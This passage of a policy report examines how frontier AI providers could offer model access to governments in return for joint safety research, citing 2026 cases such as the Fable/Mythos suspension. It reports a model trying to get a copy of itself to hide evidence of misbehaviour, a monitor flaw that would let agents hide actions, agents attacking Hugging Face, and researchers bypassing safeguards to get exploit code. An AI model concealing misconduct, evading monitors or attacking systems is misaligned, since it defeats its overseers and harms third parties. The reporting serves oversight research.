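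The tariff works because it is what Nordhaus calls an external penalty, one that comes from a different relationship between the same countries. With an internal penalty, the other countries would cut their own emissions less, which would punish everyone. Similarly, members of a safety research program that stopped testing models to punish a free-rider would put themselves at risk, so the threat wouldn't be very believable. Withholding access to a model doesn't damage the research in this way.

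Nordhaus also found that a club can set its requirements too high. With a target carbon price of $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved most of the possible gains. With a $100 target, most countries preferred to pay the tariffs rather than join, and at medium tariff rates the average global carbon price was lower than with the $50 target. A safety programme that adds demands faster than benefits could likewise end up with fewer members and less safety work than a more modest one.

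Several of his assumptions don't fit model access well. He assumes that non-members don't retaliate, but a country with a place in the chip supply chain could. His tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them, which gives those countries a reason to carry out the threat. But a company that refuses to sell to a non-member loses revenue, so the larger the customer, the less credible it is that the company will keep refusing. Exclusion is more credible when the provider's government already wants to limit who can use the model.

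Nordhaus also rules out payments between members, because haggling over them can break up a coalition. He imagines three countries dividing a surplus of 300 by majority vote. They first agree on 100 each, but two can then vote themselves 110 each and leave 80 for the third. Whatever the division, some majority can improve on it. Members would have less to fight over if they each received a standard access package than if they had to divide a sum of money. Nordhaus makes an exception for the poorest countries, which he would excuse from the dues until their incomes rise.

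### What a promise of access is worth

The illustration has so far treated access as certain, but a government that joins only has a promise. Its value depends on how far access improves on the country's outside option, meaning what it can obtain without joining, and on whether the provider is likely to deliver:

worth of access = p × (value of frontier access − value of the outside option)

Here p is the government's own estimate of the chance that the provider will honour its promise. Suppose frontier access is worth 12 to the country and its outside option is worth 4. If p is 0.4, the promise is worth 3.2, which is less than the 4 the country loses by joining, so it refuses. If p is 0.6, a promise of the same model is worth 4.8, and the country joins.

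| Frontier access | Outside option | p | Worth of access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | Refuse |
| 12 | 4 | 0.6 | 4.8 | Join |
| 12 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | Refuse |
| 20 | 4 | 0.3 | 4.8 | Join |

The last two rows change the value of the models. If better free models raise the value of the outside option from 4 to 6, a country that would have joined now refuses. If the frontier model becomes much better, a country may join even though it thinks the provider will probably not deliver what it promised.

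Nobody can measure p precisely, and events such as the American suspension of foreign access in June 2026 can lower it suddenly. It is easier to work out how high p would have to be for the country to gain by joining. With values of 12 and 4, the break-even point is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. Officials can then debate whether the provider is more likely than not to keep its word, a question they have some experience with.

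The formula assumes that a country that loses access falls back on its outside option, which leaves out the harm of losing a model it has come to depend on. Suppose the country has rebuilt its tax office around the model, so losing access would leave it worse off by an extra 3. With p at 0.6, there is a 0.4 chance of that loss, which lowers the value of the promise by 1.2, from 4.8 to 3.6. The country should then refuse, or join without rebuilding the tax office.

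### When a provider will make the offer

The provider has a participation constraint too. It will offer access only if it gains more from the recipient's contribution than it loses by providing access. In the illustration, each new member's work yields 1 to every country, including the provider's. If serving the new member costs the provider 0.3 in computing and staff, and it expects to lose another 0.5 through misuse, the total is 0.8 and it gains by making the offer. If the expected loss from misuse rises to 0.9, the total is 1.2 and the provider declines.

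The ten countries together might still have gained from the offer the provider declined. The new member's work would have been worth a combined 10 to them, against a joining cost of 5 and an access cost of 1.2. But the provider pays for the whole incentive and receives only a tenth of the benefit, so it now faces the free-riding problem that the recipients faced before. Other members could share the cost, or the new member could offer something the provider values more than the average participant does, such as evaluators who find a serious flaw before a launch.

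The provider may also underestimate the harm from giving access. Dennis and colleagues point out that harm from misuse would cross borders, and could be worse in poorer countries with fewer means of responding. A provider that counts only its own losses could therefore give access too freely. This is a reason to give the other members some say in who receives access.

Computing accounts for more of the cost of providing a model than of providing ordinary software. Every answer uses computing capacity that the company could use to train its next model or serve customers at home. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht compares the resulting risk for importing countries to dealing with an oil cartel, because an exporter can restrict supply and blame a shortage. A large country that wants a model for its whole civil service needs much more computing capacity than one that wants it for a few cyber-defence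 teams.

What a country gains by joining also depends on how the providing government views the race with its rival. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how a government would reason if it expected advanced AI to bring a decisive military advantage. Such a government would want to limit what its rival can learn about or obtain, so it would guard its best models from third countries too. Sharing models with a middle power on good terms with both Washington and Beijing could then seem risky, even though the country's neutrality might make it a good place for joint research.

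### How much better is the frontier?

How much a country gains from model access, compared with using free or cheap models, depends on the frontier premium. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defines this as the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Leicht writes that open models are usually a generation behind. Their developers copy what works at the frontier, sometimes by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers.

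How far open models trail the best models in ability depends on both the time lag and how fast the best models are improving. Suppose, for illustration, that open models are six months behind. If the best models' ability on some measure doubles every year, open models have about 70 percent of it. If it doubles every three months, they have a quarter. The value of the difference also depends on the task. Last year's model may be good enough for a hospital that wants discharge letters summarised, but it may not be for a bank that has to fix flaws in its software before criminals find them.

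Leicht makes the strongest case that the difference matters, partly on security grounds. He argues that criminals and hostile states will have models close to the best, because they can steal the best models, bypass their safeguards or download open models that are nearly as good. A country that defends itself with weaker AI is therefore at a disadvantage. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether better models will help attackers or defenders more.

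Part of Leicht's argument is weaker than it looks, because defenders can use the same open models as attackers. The argument therefore depends on attackers obtaining something better, or on defenders getting a model first. A defender who gets a powerful model a few months before criminals have its equivalent can use the time to find and fix weak points. That advantage lasts only until open models catch up, so a programme would have to renew early access with each generation of models, which would at least give members a continuing reason to stay.

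He also argues that companies with slightly worse AI could lose business to foreign rivals, as financial traders already do when their connections are a fraction of a second slower. Officials with weak AI, he adds, could be overwhelmed by legal challenges and regulatory filings written with strong AI. These are forecasts, and Leicht doesn't claim that every use will need the best model. A government could test the forecasts in each sector by giving two groups of officials different models for the same work, then use the results in place of the invented 12 and 4.

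Winter-Levy and his co-authors use the frontier premium and the speed of progress to define four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, partly because the developers have learned to prevent distillation. The US keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies press for tight limits on who can use models with military and cyber capabilities well beyond today's.

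In a world like that, middle powers would gain the most from access but would be least likely to get it. The frontier model might be worth 20 to them and the outside option only 4, but p would fall as Washington tightened its limits. Washington would also think it had more to lose from every offer. Where the premium is small, providers can share their models with much less worry, but outsiders already have almost the same thing and won't give up much to join.

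The bargain is therefore most likely to work when the premium is large enough to matter but not so large that governments treat the models as weapons. Fast progress could make that period short. A country that expects a chokepoint would do well to negotiate early, while its contribution still seems hard to replace. Winter-Levy and his co-authors give similar advice about leverage. They argue that a position at a bottleneck in the AI supply chain is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in those that are worst for middle powers. They warn that countries that wait for certainty may act too late.

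### Would markets spread AI anyway?

A sceptic can object that benefit sharing is redundant because companies want customers and software is easy to distribute, so a country can benefit from a model without building one. Dennis and colleagues took this possibility seriously in early 2025. By then, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, the price of using leading models was falling, and most of the world could run free models near the frontier.

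Their cost figures gave some support to the other side. A million input tokens and a million output tokens on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they considered moderate monthly use, cost about $18, or roughly 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. A subsidy could widen access in these countries even where the model was on sale, but prices have little to do with whether Germany or Japan would join a safety programme.

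The objection is serious for any programme that mainly offers ordinary use of a model on general sale. In the formula, an outsider that can buy the frontier model has an outside option nearly as good as membership. Access then adds almost nothing to the gain from joining, however much better the frontier model is than open-weight models. The provider could widen the gap by refusing to sell to outsiders, but it would lose sales and goodwill.

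Commercial access isn't guaranteed, however. Leicht points out that a buyer usually can't enforce the conditions of an ordinary subscription, and that young companies keep changing their prices and products. An exporter can also raise its charges, ration capacity or cut a country off altogether. So an outsider's access has its own chance of lasting, which we can call q. If losing the frontier model means falling back on the same free alternative in either case, the gain from membership is:

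(p − q) × (value of frontier access − value of the free alternative)

With values of 12 and 4, suppose the government thinks that membership gives it a 0.6 chance of keeping access and that a subscription gives it 0.4. Membership then adds only 1.6, less than the 4 it needs. If the programme could raise p to 0.95, membership would add 4.4 and the country would join. Where a model is on open sale, the programme offers more reliable access, so a vague promise of continued access isn't worth the cost of joining.

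Separate deals can also improve the outside option. Leicht wants most middle powers to sign government-backed agreements with developers that set the terms for both ministries and companies. He considers the technology agreement between Britain and the US the closest example, though it has stalled. A country that can get such a deal without lending evaluators has less reason to join a safety programme, so a provider that wants members shouldn't offer better terms outside the programme than inside it.

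A programme could also offer things that markets are unlikely to supply, such as deep research access or the use of a restricted model like Mythos. The redundancy objection is much weaker for these offers, though fewer countries have the staff to use them.

### Where the simple model misleads

Countries differ, so a standard offer won't attract them equally. Across the versions of Nordhaus's club that included a tariff, Canada joined 88 percent of the time and South Africa 45 percent, mainly because South Africa's economy is more carbon-intensive, which would make the cuts expensive. The value of AI access varies too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* notes that middle powers, unlike the least developed countries, have functioning economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, according to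 Dennis and colleagues, and a frontier model is of little direct use to them. Ethiopia and South Korea might both need 4 units of reward to join, but Ethiopia might get only 2 from the same access.

Each participant's work also has the same value in the illustration, but in practice the tenth team to test a model in English adds less than the first to test it in Amharic. A programme may also produce nothing useful until it has enough specialists in one place. A country loses less by joining if it keeps some of the benefit of its work. If it gains trained evaluators worth 2 units, it loses only 2 by joining, and a much weaker promise of access would be enough to make up the loss. Making the work more useful to participants may therefore be cheaper than offering them a larger reward.

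A government may want things that are hard to compare with access. It may join for the prestige of working alongside larger powers, or refuse because the conditions look humiliating. More countries now want control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. A government that strongly prefers control could value a foreign model on foreign terms less than a weaker one it can run itself, and a higher p wouldn't make joining much more attractive.

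Nordhaus deliberately leaves out party politics, ideology and short-sightedness, but the history of Kyoto suggests that they matter a great deal. American negotiators were deeply involved in designing the protocol, yet the United States didn't ratify it. In Canada, Barrett recounts, the government that ratified it didn't adopt the policies needed to comply, and the next government gave up on the target. A joint programme would face similar changes of government, and the minister who signs could leave office before the first evaluators take up their posts.

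Domestic AI companies complicate the decision further. Leicht describes a government that has spent a few hundred million on a national developer, which reports that all is going well. Admitting that the country needs a foreign model would mean admitting that the money was wasted, so ministers wait another year. Such a government could turn down an offer that meets every condition in the formula. A provider might have a better chance of persuading it by including the national company in the joint research, even if offering a larger share of access would cost less.

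## Choosing what kind of model access to offer

The value of promised access depends on what the recipient may do with the model. A clause that grants "research access" could mean a few thousand free queries or a copy of the model in a guarded room. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, held a meeting on the subject in May 2026. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reported that there was still no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards. A country that signs before settling the definition could lend its best evaluators and receive little more access than a subscription provides.

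### A common vocabulary

RUSI has published its own attempt at a vocabulary. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts and describe three levels of access for outside evaluators:

- **AL1, or black-box access.** The evaluator sends queries and sees the answers, with only basic documentation.
- **AL2, or grey-box access.** The evaluator also sees parts of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. They may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and they get fuller documents about its training and safeguards.
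- **AL3, or white-box access.** The evaluator sees everything, including the weights (the trained parameters), the training data and the company's internal test findings.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access would help someone steal a model, get round its safeguards or do other damage. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. They call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

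For each risk, they list technical controls, such as login credentials that expire automatically, procedural controls, such as staff vetting, and contractual controls, such as a duty to report a breach. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls but shares responsibility for almost all the others with the evaluator. A country that wants deep access therefore needs its own security staff.

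The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A company may also suspect that a state institute will pass what it learns to its country's intelligence service. A programme would have to address that separately, for example by barring the institute from sharing model details with other agencies.

### The ladder of access

An offer can specify access more precisely than three levels allow. The most limited access is the public interface, the same chat window or programming interface that customers pay for. Researchers can use it to test how the product responds to ordinary users, such as whether it refuses to write a phishing email in Tamil. It is a poor basis for calling a model safe, because researchers see answers only to the questions they thought of. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024)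 found that companies could suspend the accounts of researchers who tested their safeguards, and that most companies weren't clear enough about when a model had changed, so other teams had trouble repeating the work.

Higher usage limits let researchers look for rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts, a team limited to 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of seeing this, while a team with 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance. But a competitor also needs many queries to distill a model. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models this way. A provider will therefore want to watch for suspicious patterns.

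The next level of access is a version with some safeguards relaxed, for vetted testers. If the public version refuses to plan an attack on a water pump, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could have planned the attack. With the safeguard off, the tester can measure how much a criminal would gain by getting round it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving outside evaluators such versions "where appropriate", but doesn't define the phrase. The danger is that the tester, or anyone who steals the tester's password, has a model that could help them commit a crime.

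Pre-release access lets researchers test a model while the company can still change it or delay the launch, though they may get nothing deeper than the ordinary interface. They can also compare checkpoints, which are saved versions from different stages of development. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes such a comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in July 2026. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the versions it was compared with. A leak before release could reveal a company's plans to its rivals, or expose abilities that nobody has yet prepared defences against.

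Fine-tuning lets researchers test how little training it takes to remove a model's safeguards. A national institute could also train a model on its own country's tax rules, then check whether the safeguards survive the kind of customisation its ministries will want. Fine-tuning belongs to the middle tier, but Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to alter a model as riskier overall than the ability to read its weights. That rating covers every kind of alteration, and fine-tuning a separate copy on the company's own machines is much safer than editing the model that customers use. The main remaining danger is that someone misuses the altered copy.

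Reasoning traces are the working notes a model writes before it answers, and activations are the numbers inside it as it processes text. Both can help researchers tell whether a model behaves well generally or only when it notices that it is being tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates models, raised this problem after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection, and that conventional pre-release tests can't rule this out without deep access to internal systems. Traces and activations would also help someone copy the model, so Hurel and colleagues rate both theft and accidental exposure as high risks.

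Researchers who can use a model's weights in a secure facility can run almost any test they devise and repeat it years later on exactly the same model. The risk is that the whole model could be stolen or leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers unrestricted access to the files of its LLaMA model, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A company is more likely to let foreign researchers visit a facility in its own country than to send weights abroad.

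Hurel and colleagues sort their controls by risk rather than by tier, so the match with each rung is approximate:

| Rung | RUSI tier | Security the host country needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | AL1 | Ordinary account security and a safe place to store any successful attacks on the safeguards |
| Higher usage limits | AL1 | Named users, multifactor login and consent to the company's review of queries |
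| Relaxed safeguards | Nearest to AL2 | Vetted staff, hardware login keys, session logs and protected transcripts |
| Pre-release version | Any tier | Controls for the chosen tier, plus confidentiality terms and credentials that expire after the test |
| Fine-tuning | AL2 | An isolated copy, agreed limits on training data and deletion of the altered model afterwards |
| Reasoning traces and activations | AL2 for selected data, AL3 for full access | A workspace from which staff can't export data, or a desk at the company |
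| Weights in a secure facility | AL3 | A guarded site, shielded hardware, no route for copying files out and monitoring of insiders |

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, suggested giving researchers the minimum access sufficient for their work. That is a good rule for a single study, but a long-running programme also needs a quick way to grant more access, since a tester who finds something strange through the public interface may need reasoning traces to explain it.

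### What recipients got in 2026

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders. Arrangements of each kind existed in 2026 and differed greatly in what recipients could see and say.

UK AISI is the leading example of a middle power's government testing models before release. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its access depends on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first companies to sign one. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named UK AISI among its outside testers and said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. OpenAI reports outside assessors' findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant".

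This work can continue for months. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, describes weekly attempts by UK AISI to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using tools the public didn't have. A country could learn far more this way than from one test just before a launch. UK AISI has published results in its own name, as it did for Mythos. However, a voluntary agreement gives it no right to see the next model.

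American agencies may get a more regular arrangement. An executive order that President Trump signed around the start of June 2026 asks developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House. This too is voluntary. A middle power could ask to test models during part of those 30 days, which would delay the company less than a separate test afterwards.

Project Glasswing provides use access for cyber defence. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Mythos, and its partners included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Participants use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and they share what they learn with the wider industry (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. These flaws were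 in the software they scanned, and participants could find them without studying how Mythos works.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet the company's security requirements. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times list of 14 countries, all friendly to the United States, including Canada, France, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Winter-Levy and his co-authors point out that Washington suspended access for foreigners less than two weeks after the extension.

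Anthropic picked organisations whose software matters to many people. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a defensive tool, but it doesn't reward safety research. Kenya belongs to the international testing network but isn't on the Financial Times list, while New Zealand is on the list but doesn't belong to the network. A programme that offered Mythos in return for evaluators would do little to attract New Zealand.

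The advantage may also be brief. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and fixing them. A country with too few engineers to fix its hospitals' software would gain little from finding more flaws in it.

According to Chatham House, OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. A briefing requires little from a company and could help a central bank that has no testers of its own, but the bank would have to trust the company's account of the results.

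### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The deepest access of the year went to private evaluators. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms, many of which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, vary a good deal:

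| Assessor | May see | Will do | May publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six people spend four months checking whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions of confidential material |
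| METR | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records from one large training run | Looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, setting its own priorities within that run | OpenAI says that reports will follow |
| Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, and safety documents | Spends six weeks judging the quality and coverage of those tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
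| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, including during training | Helps find and correct unwanted behaviour | Lessons and findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's redaction terms are worth copying. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Its terms on interviews are weaker. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report that it declined.

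Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics seem right that the access falls short of the promise, since employees don't usually need approval to talk to most colleagues. But even with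 limited access, assessors can find things that outsiders would miss.

An earlier pilot supports that view. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. They worked under escort on company devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without the evaluators disclosing the redactions.

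A lack of time or staff can limit an assessor as much as a lack of permissions. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days in total on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. A government that negotiates broad access for two evaluators and one week may also get more material than its evaluators can analyze themselves.

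All four assessors are private organisations, so other countries will mostly learn what the assessors are free to publish. A joint programme could place a few government evaluators in the assessors' teams, or let members' institutes read the full reports under confidentiality rules. OpenAI might find sharing the reports easier to accept, because it requires no extra access to the model.

### Combining use and research access

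To become a research partner, a country needs more than the ability to use a model. It needs permission to test the model, a version that stays the same during the test, and someone at the company who must respond to its findings. A hospital that uses a model every day, for example, has no agreed way to get the developer to change anything, and its contract may forbid tests for dangerous abilities.

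Research access has the opposite weakness. The science ministry likes it, but the finance ministry has to pay extra for vetted staff and secure rooms. In the ten-country illustration, trained evaluators made up for only half of what a country loses by joining. The other half could come from something the finance ministry can use, such as a restricted model for the teams that protect the tax system and the power grid.

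Evaluators can help the provider by finding flaws in its model, whereas widespread use ties up its computing capacity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside testing helps most in specialised or classified areas where companies lack the data or expertise. Speakers of less widely used languages could also offer expertise that companies lack. A reasonable package might therefore give deep access to a country's evaluators and let a small number of its defenders use the same model, while ordinary ministries buy subscriptions.

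The two permissions should stay separate even when one agreement grants both. An evaluator who needs a model without safeguards shouldn't share that account with a power company, and a ministry shouldn't lose its everyday service because the institute has published an embarrassing result.

### An example: testing in national languages

A hypothetical country of 20 million people has two official languages, neither of them English. Its AI institute wants to know whether a new frontier model's safeguards work in both languages, and whether an agent built on the model could break into the country's hospital network. It also wants to run the tests on its own infrastructure.

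That last wish could mean two different things. If the institute wants the model on its own computers, it needs the weights, which require the top rung of access and a guarded facility. If it only wants to keep its test questions, scoring tools and practice hospital network on its own computers, the model can stay with the company and the institute can query it remotely. Remote access is much easier to obtain and is enough to answer both of the institute's questions.

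Higher usage limits on a fixed version of the model are enough for the language test. The institute writes 500 prompts and gives each one to the model in both national languages and in English. It runs the whole set ten times, which produces 15,000 answers. If about 10 percent of the answers in one language are unsafe, 500 prompts are enough to estimate that rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. Repeating the prompts shows how much the model's answers vary, but it doesn't make up for a badly chosen set.

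For the hospital test, the institute needs a version of the model with relaxed safeguards, preferably before release. It builds a copy of the hospital's network with invented patients and lets the agent try to break in. The institute doesn't need to fine-tune the model or see its activations. If the agent seems to behave differently because it has noticed the test, the institute should have the right to ask for reasoning traces, which two of its staff could read at the company's offices.

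A core team of six, the same size as Apollo's, could do the work: a leader, two engineers, a statistician, a cyber specialist and a security officer. The institute would also hire three part-time markers for each language. Each marker would need 25 hours to read all 500 of the first run's answers in their language, at three minutes an answer. Checking the judge model is worth that time, because such models often disagreed with people in the international network's tests.

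The security measures can be modest for the language test and stricter for the hospital test:

- Only vetted staff can use the relaxed version, with hardware login keys and from one locked room.
- The practice network has no connection to real hospitals or to the open internet, except for a controlled link to the model.
- The institute and the company both keep logs, and each must tell the other about a breach within an agreed number of hours.
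- Access ends automatically on a set date, and someone checks that no forgotten account still works.

The practice network needs the most care. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the summer, so a foreign institute can't assume an agent will stay inside the network. The team should rehearse everything on an open-weight model first, because finding a missing firewall rule is safer with a weaker agent.

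The institute also has to protect its questions, because the company will see them. If the company trains its next model on them, that model may pass the test without being any safer. The contract should forbid this, and the institute should still write some new questions for each model.

The institute could base its publication terms on Apollo's and add a deadline. It would send the company a draft, and the company would have 30 days to correct errors and request redactions of confidential material. The institute could then publish its methods and the failure rate in each language, and say where the company had asked it to remove something. It would hold back working attacks until the company and the hospitals had fixed the weaknesses. If the institute tests a pre-release version and the company cancels the launch but keeps using the model internally, the terms should still allow the institute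 to give its findings to the programme's other members.

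## Making promised access hard to withdraw

A country that wants to run tests like these must first vet staff, build a secure room and perhaps change its laws, but the provider can end the country's access in an afternoon. This is a commitment problem, because the country has to act first and the provider has no convincing way to bind itself to do its part later.

A country can lose by joining if the provider withdraws access early, because most of the cost comes first. In the ten-country illustration, joining costs 5. Suppose the country spends 4 of this in the first year, when it sets up its institute, and access is worth 2 a year for three years. If the provider keeps its promise, the country receives 6 and comes out 1 ahead, leaving aside the small return from its own work. If the provider stops after a year, the country has spent 4 and received 2.

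The provider can also exploit the country without cutting it off. After the first year, the country still expects access worth 4 and has only 1 left to contribute, so it would accept new demands worth almost 3 rather than leave. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A government that foresees this risk may refuse to join, even if the provider has no such plan.

Spreading the costs over time helps. If a cost of only 2 fell in the first year, a country that lost access at the end of that year would break even. But a half-built institute isn't much use, and a provider with its own doubts will want to see staff and rules in place before it grants deep access.

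Access promised in good faith can still be withdrawn. Governments change, a new model may be more dangerous than the last, and the company and its home government can each stop access without the other's consent. The US government intervened twice in 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber-defence scheme. President Trump had signed an executive order on pre-release testing a week earlier. RUSI points out that under the order US agencies see a model before any other "trusted partner" and that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. Allies therefore can't tell in advance which models they will have to wait for.

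At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords exchange from four days later, in which one peer said that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic did not mention a deadline in its statements.

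Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion, found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. It also reported that the US government's own testing centre considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

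A more serious explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group would use the flaw to gain access to Mythos's abilities, but this rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. On the record, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and the control would then end (InfoQ, 2026).

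American organisations got access back first. On 26 June, in a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without an export licence (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The exemption covered organisations on an attached list and the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Anthropic described the organisations as American.

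Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised US agencies more early access and a share of its computing power for testing and research. When Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted, it was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos for Glasswing's foreign partners, even though the reported flaw was in Fable's safeguards.

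Allied governments had little influence on this. In the Lords, a peer asked whether Britain had sought an assurance that the US would restore access once Anthropic fixed the flaw. The minister replied that it wasn't for her to discuss American export decisions. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian, but RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the order.

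### The dispute over Britain's testers

UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, so the June order came too late to prevent those tests. But Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had the model.

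On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic had apparently already agreed, but the company declined to comment.

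The report came two days after Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump in New York. Burnham argued on the trip that UK AISI should play a leading role in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Trump's representatives and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would be able to test models before release and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure this access. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome"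 (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, NDTV Profit).

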